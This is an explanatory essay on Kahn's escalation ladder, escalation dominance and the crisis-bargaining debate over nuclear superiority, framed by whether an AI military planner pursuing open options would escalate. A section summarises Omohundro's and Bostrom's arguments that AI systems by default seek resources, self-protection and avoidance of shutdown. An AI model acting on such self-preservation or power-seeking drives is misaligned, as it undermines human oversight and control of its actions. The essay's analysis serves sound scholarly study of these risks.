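# Escalation dominance and power-seeking: would an AI planner that keeps its options open escalate?

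## The escalation ladder and the idea of power-seeking

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Cold War strategists pictured it as a ladder, from a diplomatic quarrel at the bottom to all-out nuclear war at the top. Many of them thought that a state gains by holding a marked advantage at the levels the fighting might reach, and they called that advantage escalation dominance. Power-seeking is a term from research on how artificial agents choose, where it means choosing actions that keep or widen the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Several researchers have argued that agents with very different goals would seek power.

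Together, the two ideas raise a question about AI planners, meaning AI systems that choose or recommend military actions in pursuit of a stated objective. If most objectives reward having options, and military superiority at each level of violence provides options, would a planner tend to escalate? The inference that it would has gaps, and understanding them requires knowing what the rungs of the ladder are and what it means for an agent to have options.

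### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, gave the ladder its best-known form in *On Escalation* (1965, reissued in 2010). Five years earlier, in *On Thermonuclear War*, he had written as though escalation would probably get out of control. The Cuban Missile Crisis came between the two books, and according to Prospect magazine, its peaceful end suggested that governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. Threats mattered as much as fighting in Kahn's account. The Harvard Crimson's review (1965) explained that the nuclear balance discouraged states from using force and so made threats a major means of coercion.

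Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs, which six thresholds divide into seven groups. Crossing a threshold changes the character of the conflict, and Kahn thought that once a war had started, no line was clearer than the one between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* compares escalation to a game of chicken, in which one side steps up because it believes the other will find the added risk intolerable and give way, while knowing that the other may step up in turn. The sample rungs below follow Kahn's descriptions as reproduced in *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a hobbyists' page on Baloogan Campaign Wiki.

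| Group | Rungs | Threshold at its lower edge | A sample rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | None | 1, ostensible crisis: talk of crisis that nobody quite believes |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Don't rock the boat | 6, significant mobilization: a modest call-up that hints at more |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Nuclear war is unthinkable | 12, large conventional war |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | No nuclear use | 21, exemplary local nuclear war: a first deliberate use, mainly to warn or bargain |
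| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Central sanctuary | 26, demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland, perhaps on empty desert |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Central war | 34, slow-motion counterforce war: weeks or months of hunting the other side's weapons |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | City targeting | 44, spasm war: everything fired, with no control |

Nuclear weapons first appear on Kahn's ladder at rung 15, "barely nuclear war", six rungs before the "no nuclear use" threshold is crossed. Kahn reasoned that a weapon at rung 15 goes off by accident or without authority, or that one side fires it deliberately and pretends otherwise, so both sides can still treat the convention against deliberate use as intact. Thresholds depend on what the two sides take an act to mean, and they can disagree. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a strike in western Bosnia because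 the missiles suited the target, but Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation.

In passages later collected by the Hudson Institute, which he helped found, Kahn calls the ladder a "methodological device", a convenient list of a strategist's options rather than a law of how crises unfold. There are many paths from a small crisis to all-out war, and nobody has to follow them. A whole chapter of the book covers the metaphor's defects. Kahn also suggested another image, a lift in a seven-storey department store, where decision-makers get out at a floor and choose from what it offers.

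The Georgetown article compared the ladder with the first eight months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and found a close match. Troops massed on the border (rungs 5 and 6), Russia invaded (rung 12), missiles hit civilians far from the front (rung 13), and in October 2022 Russia annexed Donetsk and Luhansk, which the article treats as a declaration of limited conventional war (rung 14). A few rungs came late or not at all. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was made after the events and a list of 44 rungs, many of them broad, will match something in almost any war. It does show that the ladder gives people terms for describing a war, but not that it predicts the next step. *Reconstructing the Ladder*, published in The Strategy Bridge, gives a reason to doubt that it does. Opponents make their own choices and accidents happen, so escalation can turn out more slippery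 or more rigid than anyone expected.

A single ladder also doesn't distinguish between what strategists call vertical and horizontal escalation. In vertical escalation, a state raises the intensity of a conflict by using new weapons or attacking kinds of target it had spared, as the United States did when it firebombed Tokyo in March 1945. In horizontal escalation, it widens the conflict's area or draws in new participants. Iraq tried to do this in 1991 when it fired missiles at Israel, hoping to change a war it was losing. Kahn also described compound escalation, rung 13 on his ladder, in which a state responds to a crisis in one theatre by acting in a quite separate one. Its attraction is that each act can stay fairly low on the ladder while the overall level of conflict rises. A planner could therefore escalate a good deal without taking any single step that looked drastic.

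### Why very different goals might share the same means

The case for power-seeking began as an informal argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still cause harm. He claimed that a sufficiently advanced system of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The system will tend to improve itself, protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. It doesn't need to want power for its own sake to have these tendencies, because a machine that has been switched off or has run out of computing time makes little progress on most goals. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once imagined an AI that was given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turned the whole Earth into computers to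 help with the work.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things are useful to all of them. Together, the theses imply that a system's intelligence is no reason to expect it to have decent aims, but that an observer can still predict something about its conduct without knowing those aims.

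Omohundro's argument describes what a system does by default, since he qualifies it with "unless explicitly counteracted". This qualification matters when applying the argument to war, because designers who build limits on targets or weapons into a planner are trying to counteract the default. The informal argument cannot settle whether they succeed.

The other difficulty is what "useful" means. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but whether it does depends on the alternative it is compared with. Buying missiles may raise a state's chance of keeping a disputed island compared with doing nothing, but lower it compared with signing a treaty. The claim that resources are useful for "most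 goals" leaves out these comparisons, which are the hard part in a crisis.

### States, actions, rewards and patience

To turn the informal argument into mathematics, researchers mostly used the Markov decision process, a model of one agent moving among situations. A bus trip can illustrate its few parts.

Ana lives in a village with a bus to the nearest town. The *states* are the places she can be: home, the town square, the cinema, the swimming pool and the library. She can reach the last three only from the square. Her *actions* are to stay where she is or to move on, and every move takes an hour. The *rewards* are numbers for how much she values an hour in each place: 1 for home, 3 for the cinema and 0 for everywhere else. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures her patience. A reward one hour later is multiplied by γ, a reward two hours later by γ²,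 and so on.

Assume for simplicity that the hours never run out. If Ana stays at home, her total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If she takes the bus, she gets nothing for the hour in the square and then 3 an hour at the cinema, for a total of 3γ/(1 − γ). The bus is better whenever γ is above one third. With γ at 0.9, the trip is worth 27 and staying is worth 10. If Ana is impatient, with γ at 0.2, the trip is worth 0.75 and staying is worth 1.25, so she stays at home.

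Now suppose one of her neighbours likes the pool best and another the library. If they are patient enough, they catch the same bus. If the villagers' favourites divide evenly among home, cinema, pool and library, three in four patient villagers will travel to a square that none of them values in order to reach what lies beyond it. This is a simple example of power-seeking. The proportion depends on the map, though. If the pool and the library close for good, and favourites divide evenly between home and the cinema, only half the villagers have a reason to go.

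Whether the planner would escalate depends partly on which outcomes it can reach from each level of conflict. The argument for escalation works only if some high rung puts many outcomes within reach that were out of reach lower down. Nothing in Kahn's list guarantees such a rung, and a country in ruins has few options left.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. That is harmless in the village, but in a war the description of a state must include any history that still matters. Kahn warned that people can seldom restore customs and conventions once somebody has shattered them, so a conventional war before and after the first use of a nuclear weapon is in two different states, even if both armies stand where they stood before. The model also has only one decision-maker. It treats an enemy as part of the surroundings,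 like the bus timetable, but real enemies change their behaviour when they see what the other side is doing.

### Having the means, standing high and moving up

Saying loosely that an AI "seeks escalation" conflates three things. A state can have the *means* to escalate, such as missiles, reserves or a fleet in the right place. It can occupy a high *position*, meaning that the conflict is already at an upper rung. And it can make a *movement*, an act that takes the conflict from one rung to another. A state's means don't determine its position, since a nuclear power at peace has ample means and a low position, while a small state fighting for survival with its last reserves has little means and a high position.

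Kahn thought that the means to escalate could influence events even if no one moved up the ladder. He wrote that the upper rungs "often cast a long shadow before them" and influence events well below the level at which anyone fires a shot or even threatens to. Similarly, he thought a state with a credible capability to use nuclear weapons first was less likely to use it, or even to threaten its use openly, than to benefit from the extra pressure it gave in an intense crisis. If that is right, a planner that wanted options would have a reason to acquire such forces, but this alone would give it no reason to use them.

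The separation is imperfect because acquiring the means can itself be a step up the ladder. Mobilization is rung 6. Putting forces on "super-ready status" is rung 11, and evacuating a fifth of the population, which kills nobody and leaves a government freer to run risks, is rung 17. How escalatory such preparations are also changes over time. Kahn observed that the partial alert of American bomber and missile forces had become a routine precaution that hardly anyone in the United States still objected to, though it would have drawn heavy criticism ten years earlier. A planner that built up its options slowly might therefore never appear to escalate, while the same preparations during a crisis would themselves be escalation.

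Movement up the ladder need not come from a choice to escalate, either. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities. An observer could not have inferred either side's intentions from the rungs alone. Similarly, if a conflict escalates while an AI planner is advising one side, the escalation alone is not evidence that the planner sought it.

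Self-interest does not always favor escalation. Kahn gives the example of Hitler, who deliberately avoided provoking the British after the fall of France in 1940 to weaken their will to keep fighting. A planner seeking advantage could de-escalate for a similar reason. It would usually need the other side's cooperation because, as Kahn noted, one aggressive party can start a quarrel, but an agreement usually takes both sides unless one surrenders totally.

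## How escalation dominance is supposed to work

Kahn thought that forces could influence a crisis without being used, and he called the kind of advantage that would make this possible escalation dominance. He originally defined it as a capacity that, other things being equal, gives the side possessing it "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder" (quoted in Miles 2018, *Escalation Dominance in America’s Oldest New Nuclear Strategy*). A region is a group of neighbouring rungs. A state with the stronger navy and air force might dominate the rungs of conventional war but have no advantage in a nuclear one.

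According to Kahn, escalation dominance depends on the balance of forces on the conflict's current rung, each side's estimate of what would happen on other rungs, and each side's means of moving the conflict to them. An analyst can partly assess the balance and the means by counting ships and missiles, but the estimates are beliefs that may differ between the two sides.

The Reagan administration ran into this problem in the early 1980s. It suggested answering a Warsaw Pact attack on Western Europe by attacking the Soviet Union or its allies somewhere else, such as Cuba or the Far East, where American conventional forces were clearly stronger. The United States had the means to do this. But according to *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, the idea failed once people realised that Moscow might not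 much mind losing its outlying interests if it was beating NATO in Europe.

Kahn (1970), in *The Concept of Escalation*, explained why estimates matter so much. In a limited conflict, either side could usually win by trying harder if the other side didn't match the increase, and the extra effort would often be small compared with the value of victory. Each side therefore holds back mostly because it fears that its opponent will react or overreact. When one side has escalation dominance, only the other side is supposed to have this fear.

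### From one region to every rung

Kahn's original definition does not require a state to be ahead at every level of escalation. Many strategists came to want more because an advantage at one level gives the opponent a motive to move the war to another. Miles, who worked on deterrence policy in the Obama and Trump administrations, gives the example of Russian leaders who believe that the United States would win a conventional war. They have an incentive to use nuclear weapons in a limited way, because they can compete better at that level. If the United States then builds up its own limited nuclear forces, the question becomes who would do better one level further up. Miles concludes that superiority on some levels but not all "is not true dominance", which is a stricter standard than the definition he takes from Kahn.

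American and NATO policy moved partway toward escalation dominance. In the early Cold War the United States threatened massive retaliation, an all-out nuclear strike, even in response to fairly small attacks. That threat became hard to believe once the Soviet Union could strike back. NATO replaced it with flexible response, which Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, described as being able "to respond appropriately to any level of potential attack" while posing a risk of further escalation. A state needs a range of options for this, but it doesn't need to be superior at any level. According to Miles, an opponent facing flexible response doubts that escalating would bring victory, while one facing escalation dominance expects to lose.

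In his annual report of January 1979, Brown gave American policy a new name, the countervailing strategy, and set out the reasoning behind it, according to a White House memorandum that the National Security Archive has published. Carter made the strategy an order by signing Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980. The National Security Archive (2012) counts PD-59 among the most controversial nuclear directives of the Cold War and says it was meant to give presidents more flexibility in planning and fighting a nuclear war.

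*Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, called for a flexible war plan with sub-options, so that a president could choose attacks one after another from among military targets, the industry directly supporting them, and the Soviet system of political control. Carter also wanted staff who could draw up new plans at short notice during a war. Throughout, the United States was to hold back a secure reserve large enough to attack a broader set of cities and industries later. This reserve mattered to the strategy because the Soviet Union would have no reason to stop if it had nothing left to lose.

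Carter's standard for success was that any adversary should recognize that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory" for it. If deterrence failed, American forces had to be able to keep the enemy from achieving its war aims and ensure that its losses exceeded its gains. Carter wanted the means to deny the Soviet Union a victory in what he called an era of "strategic nuclear equivalence". He didn't ask for superiority at every level of escalation, though a standard that covers every outcome sounds similar. The phrase "escalation dominance" does not appear in the released text.

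The distinction was easy to blur. Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, illustrates the case for dominance by quoting the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne. In an article published the same year as PD-59, they wrote that an adequate deterrent denies the Soviet Union "any plausible hope of success at any level of strategic conflict". Taken alone, that sentence goes little beyond what Carter had asked for, but the article's title, "Victory Is Possible", went further than he did.

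Kahn's own standard also rose. In a book published in 1984, after his death, he wrote that dominance "requires that Soviet leaders always consider conciliation to be preferable" to fighting on and escalating. "Always" made this much stricter than his earlier wording, "in a given region". The excerpts from the Hudson Institute show he knew that this required much more than the ability to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation, but he thought the American promise to defend Western Europe made it necessary. His test was still what Soviet leaders would prefer to do, so a state could in principle pass it without being able to win on each rung.

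The United States never wrote escalation dominance into its declared policy, as Fitzsimmons points out, although its planners got used to having it after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review came closest, but in Miles's reading it aimed at dominance only over minor nuclear powers such as North Korea, and at flexible response towards Russia and China. Dominance over a major power is hardest to achieve at the top of the escalation ladder, because enough of its weapons would survive any attack to retaliate, and it can buy many warheads for the price of one effective interceptor. A defence that has to stop 90 per cent of a small power's missiles to avoid unacceptable damage might have to stop 99 per cent of a large power's. Two rivals also can't both have dominance, so pursuing it can set off an arms race even if having it would calm a crisis. Peczeli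 (2025) argued in a talk that dominance through nuclear superiority was neither feasible nor advisable, though she thought a clearly inferior force was dangerous too. She recommended rough equivalence with flexible options.

Everyday usage has kept the broader idea. Analysts took up the phrase again during the conflict with Iran that began in February 2026. In *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful* (Derasat, 2026), Omar AlUbaydli defines escalation dominance as an advantage "at each rung" of the ladder. He adds that the term has no agreed mathematical form but works as a rule of thumb.

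### RAND's definition

Morgan and his colleagues at RAND define escalation dominance as the ability to hurt an opponent by escalating when the opponent cannot respond in the same way, either because it has no options for escalating or because none of them would leave it better off. They think a state might achieve this, and they treat it as a more modest alternative to the ideal, in which a state could win at any level of conflict and also choose the level at which the two sides settled the matter. A state in that ideal position would usually choose a low level, because it wants the best outcome with the smallest losses, and losses and risks tend to grow with escalation.

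This shifts attention from who is stronger on a rung to who has a good reply, and the stronger power may not have one. For instance, the United States dislikes killing large numbers of civilians, which often gives insurgents an advantage in escalation that more American firepower would not remove. A desperate opponent may also turn to irregular warfare or use its own citizens as human shields. For such reasons, the RAND team doubts that anyone can have true dominance in a challenging confrontation and treats it as an aspiration rather than a policy goal.

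They also object that calling a side dominant adds no information, because an analyst must already know what each side could do and how the other would take it before applying the label. Their example is NATO's air campaign against Serbia in 1999. NATO came close to dominance, but that does not explain how Serbian leaders gradually came to see that neither their air defences nor NATO's own bombing errors would weaken the alliance's resolve. To explain an outcome, an analyst has to spell out the choices behind the label.

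### A game with three rungs

In a small invented game, side B is thinking of challenging side A, perhaps by seizing an island. If B challenges, fighting begins on rung 1, where B has the upper hand. A can leave the fighting there or climb to rung 2, where A has the upper hand. If A climbs, B can stop at rung 2 or climb to rung 3, which is terrible for both. The table below shows how much each side values the result if the fighting stops at a given rung. The last column changes only B's payoff on rung 3.

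| Where things stop | A's payoff | B's payoff | B's payoff, changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 1 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Rung 2 | +1 | −3 | −3 |
| Rung 3 | −8 | −6 | −2 |

If B doesn't challenge, it gets 0. A's payoff in that case doesn't matter, because A has nothing to decide until B has moved. We assume for now that each side knows all these numbers.

Solving such a game means starting with the last choice and working backwards, because a player's best early choice depends on what would follow. The last choice is B's, on rung 2. With the original numbers, B gets −3 if it stops there and −6 if it climbs, so it would stop. A knows this, so its choice on rung 1 is between −2 for staying put and +1 for climbing, and it would climb. B can work this out before it acts. A challenge would end on rung 2 and give B −3, which is worse than the 0 it gets for not challenging, so B leaves the island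 alone.

A gets what it wants without fighting, even though it is losing on rung 1 and would suffer more than B on rung 3. An advantage in one region of the ladder is enough here, as in Kahn's original definition, because the rung above is bad enough to deter B from escalating to it.

Now suppose B's payoff on rung 3 is −2 instead of −6. Perhaps B has dispersed its missiles or dug better shelters, or its leaders have come to think they would not survive a defeat on rung 2. On rung 2, B now prefers climbing (−2) to stopping (−3). If A climbed to rung 2, B would climb to rung 3 and A would get −8, so A stays on rung 1 and accepts −2. B foresees this, so it challenges and gets +2.

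A's forces and the results of stopping on rungs 1 and 2 are the same as before. A would still come out ahead if the fighting stopped on rung 2, but the fighting would no longer stop there. The value of A's advantage on rung 2 therefore depends on what both sides expect on rung 3. The exact figure of −2 doesn't matter, because the result flips whenever B's payoff on rung 3 is above −3. This dependence on the next rung may help explain why strategists who began with one region of the ladder ended up worrying about the top.

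The outcome is the same if A has no means of climbing. If the forces that would win for A on rung 2 are an ocean away, B can challenge under the original payoffs and get its +2.

The definitions also give different answers in this game. With the original numbers, A has dominance by RAND's test, because A can make B worse off by climbing and B would only hurt itself further by replying. A fails the stricter test in the US Air Force doctrine that Morgan and his colleagues quote, which requires denying the enemy the opportunity to "counter-escalate". B has that opportunity, even though it doesn't want to use it. In the changed version A fails both tests, but someone who looked only at the balance on rung 2 would still call A dominant.

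### Does anybody climb?

Game theorists have reached similar results in more general models. In *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, Kilgour and Zagare (2007) study a game between a Challenger and a Defender with two levels of conflict. If Challenger makes a demand, Defender can give in, resist at the same level or escalate. Unless Defender gives in, Challenger can then escalate, and if Defender had only resisted, it can respond. Kilgour and Zagare allow for different limits on how far each side would go before giving way, which gives eight combinations of players, and they solve the game for each by working back from the last move.

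When the players know each other's preferences, nobody escalates in any of the eight cases. Either Challenger never makes its demand, or it makes the demand and Defender gives in at once. The possibility of escalation still determines which of these happens. Suppose both sides would rather back down than fight an all-out war. Challenger makes no demand, because Defender could respond by escalating, and Challenger would then back down and end up worse off than under the status quo. With only one level of conflict, the status quo would not survive between two players unwilling to fight. Adding a level can therefore make peace more stable, which was the stated rationale for flexible response.

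Kilgour and Zagare assume that both sides prefer the status quo to even a limited fight. In the changed three-rung game, B prefers fighting on rung 1, which gives it +2, to the status quo, which gives it 0, so fighting breaks out even though both sides have perfect knowledge. Kilgour and Zagare acknowledge such cases and give Prussia's war against Austria in 1866 as an example. Bismarck started it because Austrian resistance would not hurt Prussia enough to make peace more attractive than war. But a French threat to defend Austria's integrity was believable, and they think it helps explain why he offered generous terms after winning at Königgrätz.

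An earlier paper by Zagare, *Dynamics of escalation* (1990), links two deterrence games, so that one outcome of the first leads into the second. The player with escalation dominance wins in every case. (AlUbaydli is therefore not quite right that the term is missing from academic game theory.) RAND's complaint about the label applies here too, because a modeller has to settle what each player would do in the second game before deciding which is dominant.

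All these results depend on the players' freedom to stop. Garg (2026), in *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder*, removes that freedom. Two sides take turns, each must climb at least one rung per turn, and whoever crosses the nuclear threshold loses. Suppose the threshold is ten rungs up and a side can climb one or two rungs at a time. The second side can force the first to cross it by always replying so that their two moves add up to three. This leaves the first side with seven rungs to go, then four, then one, which it must climb. If the threshold is eleven rungs up, the first side can win by climbing one rung and leaving its opponent facing ten.

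In general, if a side can climb at most *m* rungs at a time, the first mover loses exactly when the number of rungs to the threshold leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *m* + 1. Adding rungs therefore doesn't steadily make the status quo safer or more dangerous, and neither side's strength affects the result. This is a reason not to assume that extra options between peace and nuclear war must reduce the danger. It is hard to draw more from the model, because it makes climbing compulsory. Garg defends this rule on the grounds that backing down in public is politically damaging, but governments in a crisis often stay where they are, and Kahn insisted that no path up his ladder was inevitable.

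A bigger problem with the three-rung game is that it assumes both sides know the payoffs. Under the original payoffs, with B's at −6 on rung 3, B might still challenge if it isn't sure A will climb. If B puts the chance of that at *q*, a challenge is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 2 − 5*q*, to B. This is more than 0 whenever *q* is below 40 per cent, so B challenges, A climbs because that gives it a higher payoff, and they end up fighting on rung 2. A's dominance fails to deter B because B doesn't believe in it. RAND makes the same proviso, writing that threats based on dominance should be powerful only to the extent that the enemy realises who has it.

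A can also be in doubt. Suppose it thinks there is a chance *p* that B would go on to rung 3. Climbing is then worth (1 − *p*) − 8*p*, or 1 − 9*p*, to A, compared with −2 for staying on rung 1, so A climbs only if *p* is less than one third. B can therefore cancel A's dominance without acquiring any weapons if it can persuade A that there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will go on to rung 3, even though that would be disastrous for B. Kahn called tactics like this the "rationality of irrationality". Every step in the game is still a decision by one side, so the game leaves out brinkmanship, where the danger is that both sides lose control of events.

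With the original numbers, an AI planner advising A would recommend having the forces for rung 2 and making sure B knows about them. It would recommend climbing only if B challenged anyway. When dominance works as its advocates intend, A wins without climbing. If the two sides fight on rung 2, B has misjudged what A could do or was willing to do.

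## Whether dominance has given states more freedom of action

In the three-rung game, side A got its way because side B feared the top rung more than losing on the rung below. The American political scientist Robert Jervis doubted that a nuclear power could rely on this kind of advantage. His book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) was largely an attack on the countervailing strategy that Brown and Carter had adopted, and one of the book's six chapters is about escalation dominance.

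### Jervis's argument

Before nuclear weapons, an army that won its battles also protected the people behind it, because the enemy had to get past the army to reach them. In Jervis's view, nuclear weapons broke that link. If two states can each absorb an attack and still destroy the other, the loser of a battle can destroy the winner. A side that is winning a tank war can't use its tanks to stop the other side from firing a missile. Before each further advance, its leaders have to decide how much risk of general destruction they will accept, and their advantage in tanks doesn't help them decide.

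By the same argument, a state that expects to lose a tank war can still deter one if any war would carry a large enough risk of getting out of control. Jervis therefore saw no need for the United States to match the Soviet Union at every level of conflict. He thought counterforce, the strategy of targeting the enemy's weapons, had made sense when arms were conventional but no longer did.

All this assumes that each side can destroy the other after being attacked. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States had escaped this mutual vulnerability, or soon would. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026), a Stimson Center report that opposes the pursuit of superiority, points out that Lieber and Press also saw a drawback. An adversary that feared a first strike might act rashly and start the war that American superiority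 was supposed to prevent. Even a real advantage at the top of the escalation ladder could therefore leave a president with less control over events.

Jervis also assumed that fighting would spread, and he considered escalation almost inevitable after any nuclear exchange. There has never been an exchange to test this. If leaders on both sides came to believe that a limited nuclear war would stay limited, an advantage in fighting one would matter again, as A's advantage on rung 2 did. But Jervis's argument may hold as long as leaders doubt that such a war would stay limited. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews several books by scholars who reject his general view of nuclear weapons, and argues that their work still supports the idea that fear of unintended escalation restrains states from going to war.

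### The side that expects to lose less

"Victory Is Possible", a 1980 paper by Colin Gray and Keith Payne, argued that a nuclear war could end very differently for the two sides. Gray and Payne wrote that attacks on Soviet weapons, combined with civil defence and missile defence, might hold American deaths to about 20 million, a level from which they thought the country could recover. They expected this limit on losses to make American threats more believable.

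Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) turned this intuition into a theory of how crises end. It starts from brinkmanship, in which each side presses the other by raising a shared risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to run the greater risk wins unless war breaks out first. A state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a war, so it is willing to run more risk. In this theory, superiority matters even if both sides could retaliate.

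Invented numbers can illustrate the theory. Suppose that getting its way is worth 10 to a government, backing down is worth 0 and nuclear war is worth −90. The expected value of pressing on with a chance *r* of war is 10(1 − *r*) − 90*r*, which is positive as long as *r* is below 10 per cent. If the government's opponent has the same stake but values war at −190, the opponent's limit is only 5 per cent, so it should give way first. But if getting its way is worth three times as much to the opponent, its limit rises to about 14 per cent and it can outlast the superior side. Kroenig allows for this, and he found some support for the idea that political stakes affect the outcome.

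Kroenig and Jervis disagree mostly about the −90 and the −190. If war would be equally ruinous for both governments, their limits are the same and the larger arsenal gives no advantage. In *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), Kroenig insists that the expected damage from nuclear war still varies meaningfully. Preble and Ruiz note that he cites 1968 testimony by Harold Brown, then secretary of the air force, that the prospect of losing a quarter of its people might not deter an enemy that expected American losses to be disproportionately higher. The strategist Charles Glaser replied that after tens of detonations on major cities, the relative size of the attacks would probably make no real difference to the result. He added that the usual damage estimates neglect fire, fallout and social collapse.

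Glaser's argument is stronger where both arsenals are large and well protected. Kroenig's is more convincing where one side has a few vulnerable weapons, since destroying some of them could save whole cities.

Preble and Ruiz also report an objection by the political scientist Todd Sechser. If arsenals determine resolve and both sides know the balance, the weaker side should concede at once and no crisis should occur. If neither side knows the balance, it cannot guide their decisions. This objection overlooks that two governments can know each other's arsenals and still misjudge how much the other cares about the dispute. But it does weaken any claim that the balance alone settles a crisis.

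### Two studies in one issue

The journal *International Organization* published Kroenig's study in January 2013, alongside one with contrary findings. Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, using the long-established International Crisis Behavior dataset. He classed a state as superior if it had the larger arsenal, and as successful if it achieved its basic goals. He later wrote that he had expected superiority not to matter and had to work out a theory to explain why it apparently did.

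The two sides argued about the results on the blog Duck of Minerva that March. *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (Kroenig 2013) reports that superior states achieved their goals 53 per cent of the time and inferior states 15 per cent. Superior states also did better in Kroenig's statistical models, which took account of conventional forces and of how states get into nuclear crises. The abstract of a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely to achieve their goals, although the raw percentages differ only by a factor of about three and a half.

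Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, asked the narrower question of whether nuclear weapons make a state's threats more effective. They collected more than 200 compellent threats (demands to change the status quo, backed by the threat of force) made between 1918 and 2001. Threats by nuclear states were no more likely to work than threats by other states, even when the nuclear state had a superior arsenal. They suggested two reasons. A state cannot use nuclear weapons to take and hold a disputed island, so a target that refuses to give up the island need not fear that the weapons will be used to seize it. Carrying out the threat would also harm the state that made it far more than most disputes could justify.

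Preble and Ruiz summarise the 2017 book as finding that states with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded in 16 per cent of coercive attempts, against 33 per cent for states without nuclear weapons. Explicit nuclear threats were rare, so the chapter *Standoffs* considers the view that nuclear weapons give a state leverage even when nobody mentions them. The percentages do not support this view, which is close to Kahn's idea that the upper rungs of the escalation ladder influence what happens on the lower ones.

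### How the counting produces the disagreement

Kroenig was right to compare the 53 per cent success rate of superior states with the 15 per cent for inferior states, because his definition of success allows both sides to fail, and both often did. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, wrote that superior and inferior states had prevailed at similar rates. This would follow if one side had to win every crisis, because 53 per cent would then be little better than a coin toss.

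Sechser and Fuhrmann had a stronger complaint about Kroenig's sample. His 20 crises became 52 observations because some involved several pairs of states and he listed each pair twice, once from each side. They compared this to an exit poll that counts every voter twice, once as supporting one candidate and once as opposing the other. Kroenig answered that scholars normally study each participant separately, since otherwise they could not record that both had failed. That justifies the extra observations but doesn't make them independent evidence. He also reported that at least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 of the 20 crises, and at least one inferior state did in 4.

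With so few cases, how a researcher counts one crisis can matter a good deal. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union got its way against the United States, Britain and France. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, so the outcome looks like evidence that superiority did not help. But Kroenig compared each pair of states separately, which made the Soviet Union superior to Britain and to France, and the crisis supplied four observations in favour of his theory. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that the United States was protecting both countries.

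Their objection noticeably changes the raw totals. Kroenig's 52 observations are 26 pairs, so his percentages correspond to roughly 14 successes for the superior side and 4 for the inferior. Moving the British and French pairs at Berlin from the superior side's successes to the inferior side's gives 12 and 6, or 46 per cent against 23. This change to a single crisis shrinks the gap from 38 percentage points to 23. When Sechser and Fuhrmann counted allied arsenals throughout, the effect disappeared.

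Kroenig thought it would be absurd to apply this rule to the Suez crisis of 1956, because it would credit Britain and France with the American arsenal. They had attacked Egypt without telling Washington, and President Eisenhower pressed them to withdraw. Kroenig reported that his main result held when he left out every state with a nuclear-armed protector. Neither always counting allied weapons nor always ignoring them fits both Berlin and Suez, so a historian would have to judge each crisis separately.

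The choice of cases matters just as much. Kroenig's list includes the Congo in 1964, where the United States helped fly in Belgian paratroopers to free hostages held by Soviet-backed rebels. The Soviet Union denounced the operation, and Kroenig recorded an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that Washington had demanded nothing of Moscow, so the case is not evidence about coercion. Kroenig replied that their own line between defending the status quo and changing it was unclear too. The American demand over Cuba defended the status quo as it stood before the Soviet missiles arrived, but sought to change the status quo as it stood just afterwards.

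Kroenig (2013) also attacked Sechser and Fuhrmann's data because he found some of the results unbelievable. In 10 of the 29 models in their online appendix, having nuclear weapons made a state significantly less likely to succeed with a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied, fairly, that scholars should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are welcome. They also suggested that weak states have good reasons to resist powerful ones, such as protecting their reputation. As Kroenig observed, this explains why weak states resist threats but not why they should be better at making them.

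Selection could explain some of it. A weak state that picks only fights it can win will have a good record, while a strong state may get what it wants before it makes a threat. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, make the general point that governments enter and leave crises according to their interests and military strength, so those who remain as a crisis escalates tend to be similarly matched in their combination of the two. Superiority could then be very useful even if stronger states don't win these crises more often. Kroenig wrote that the online appendix had ruled selection out as the explanation for the odd results, but it is hard to correct for concessions that no dataset records.

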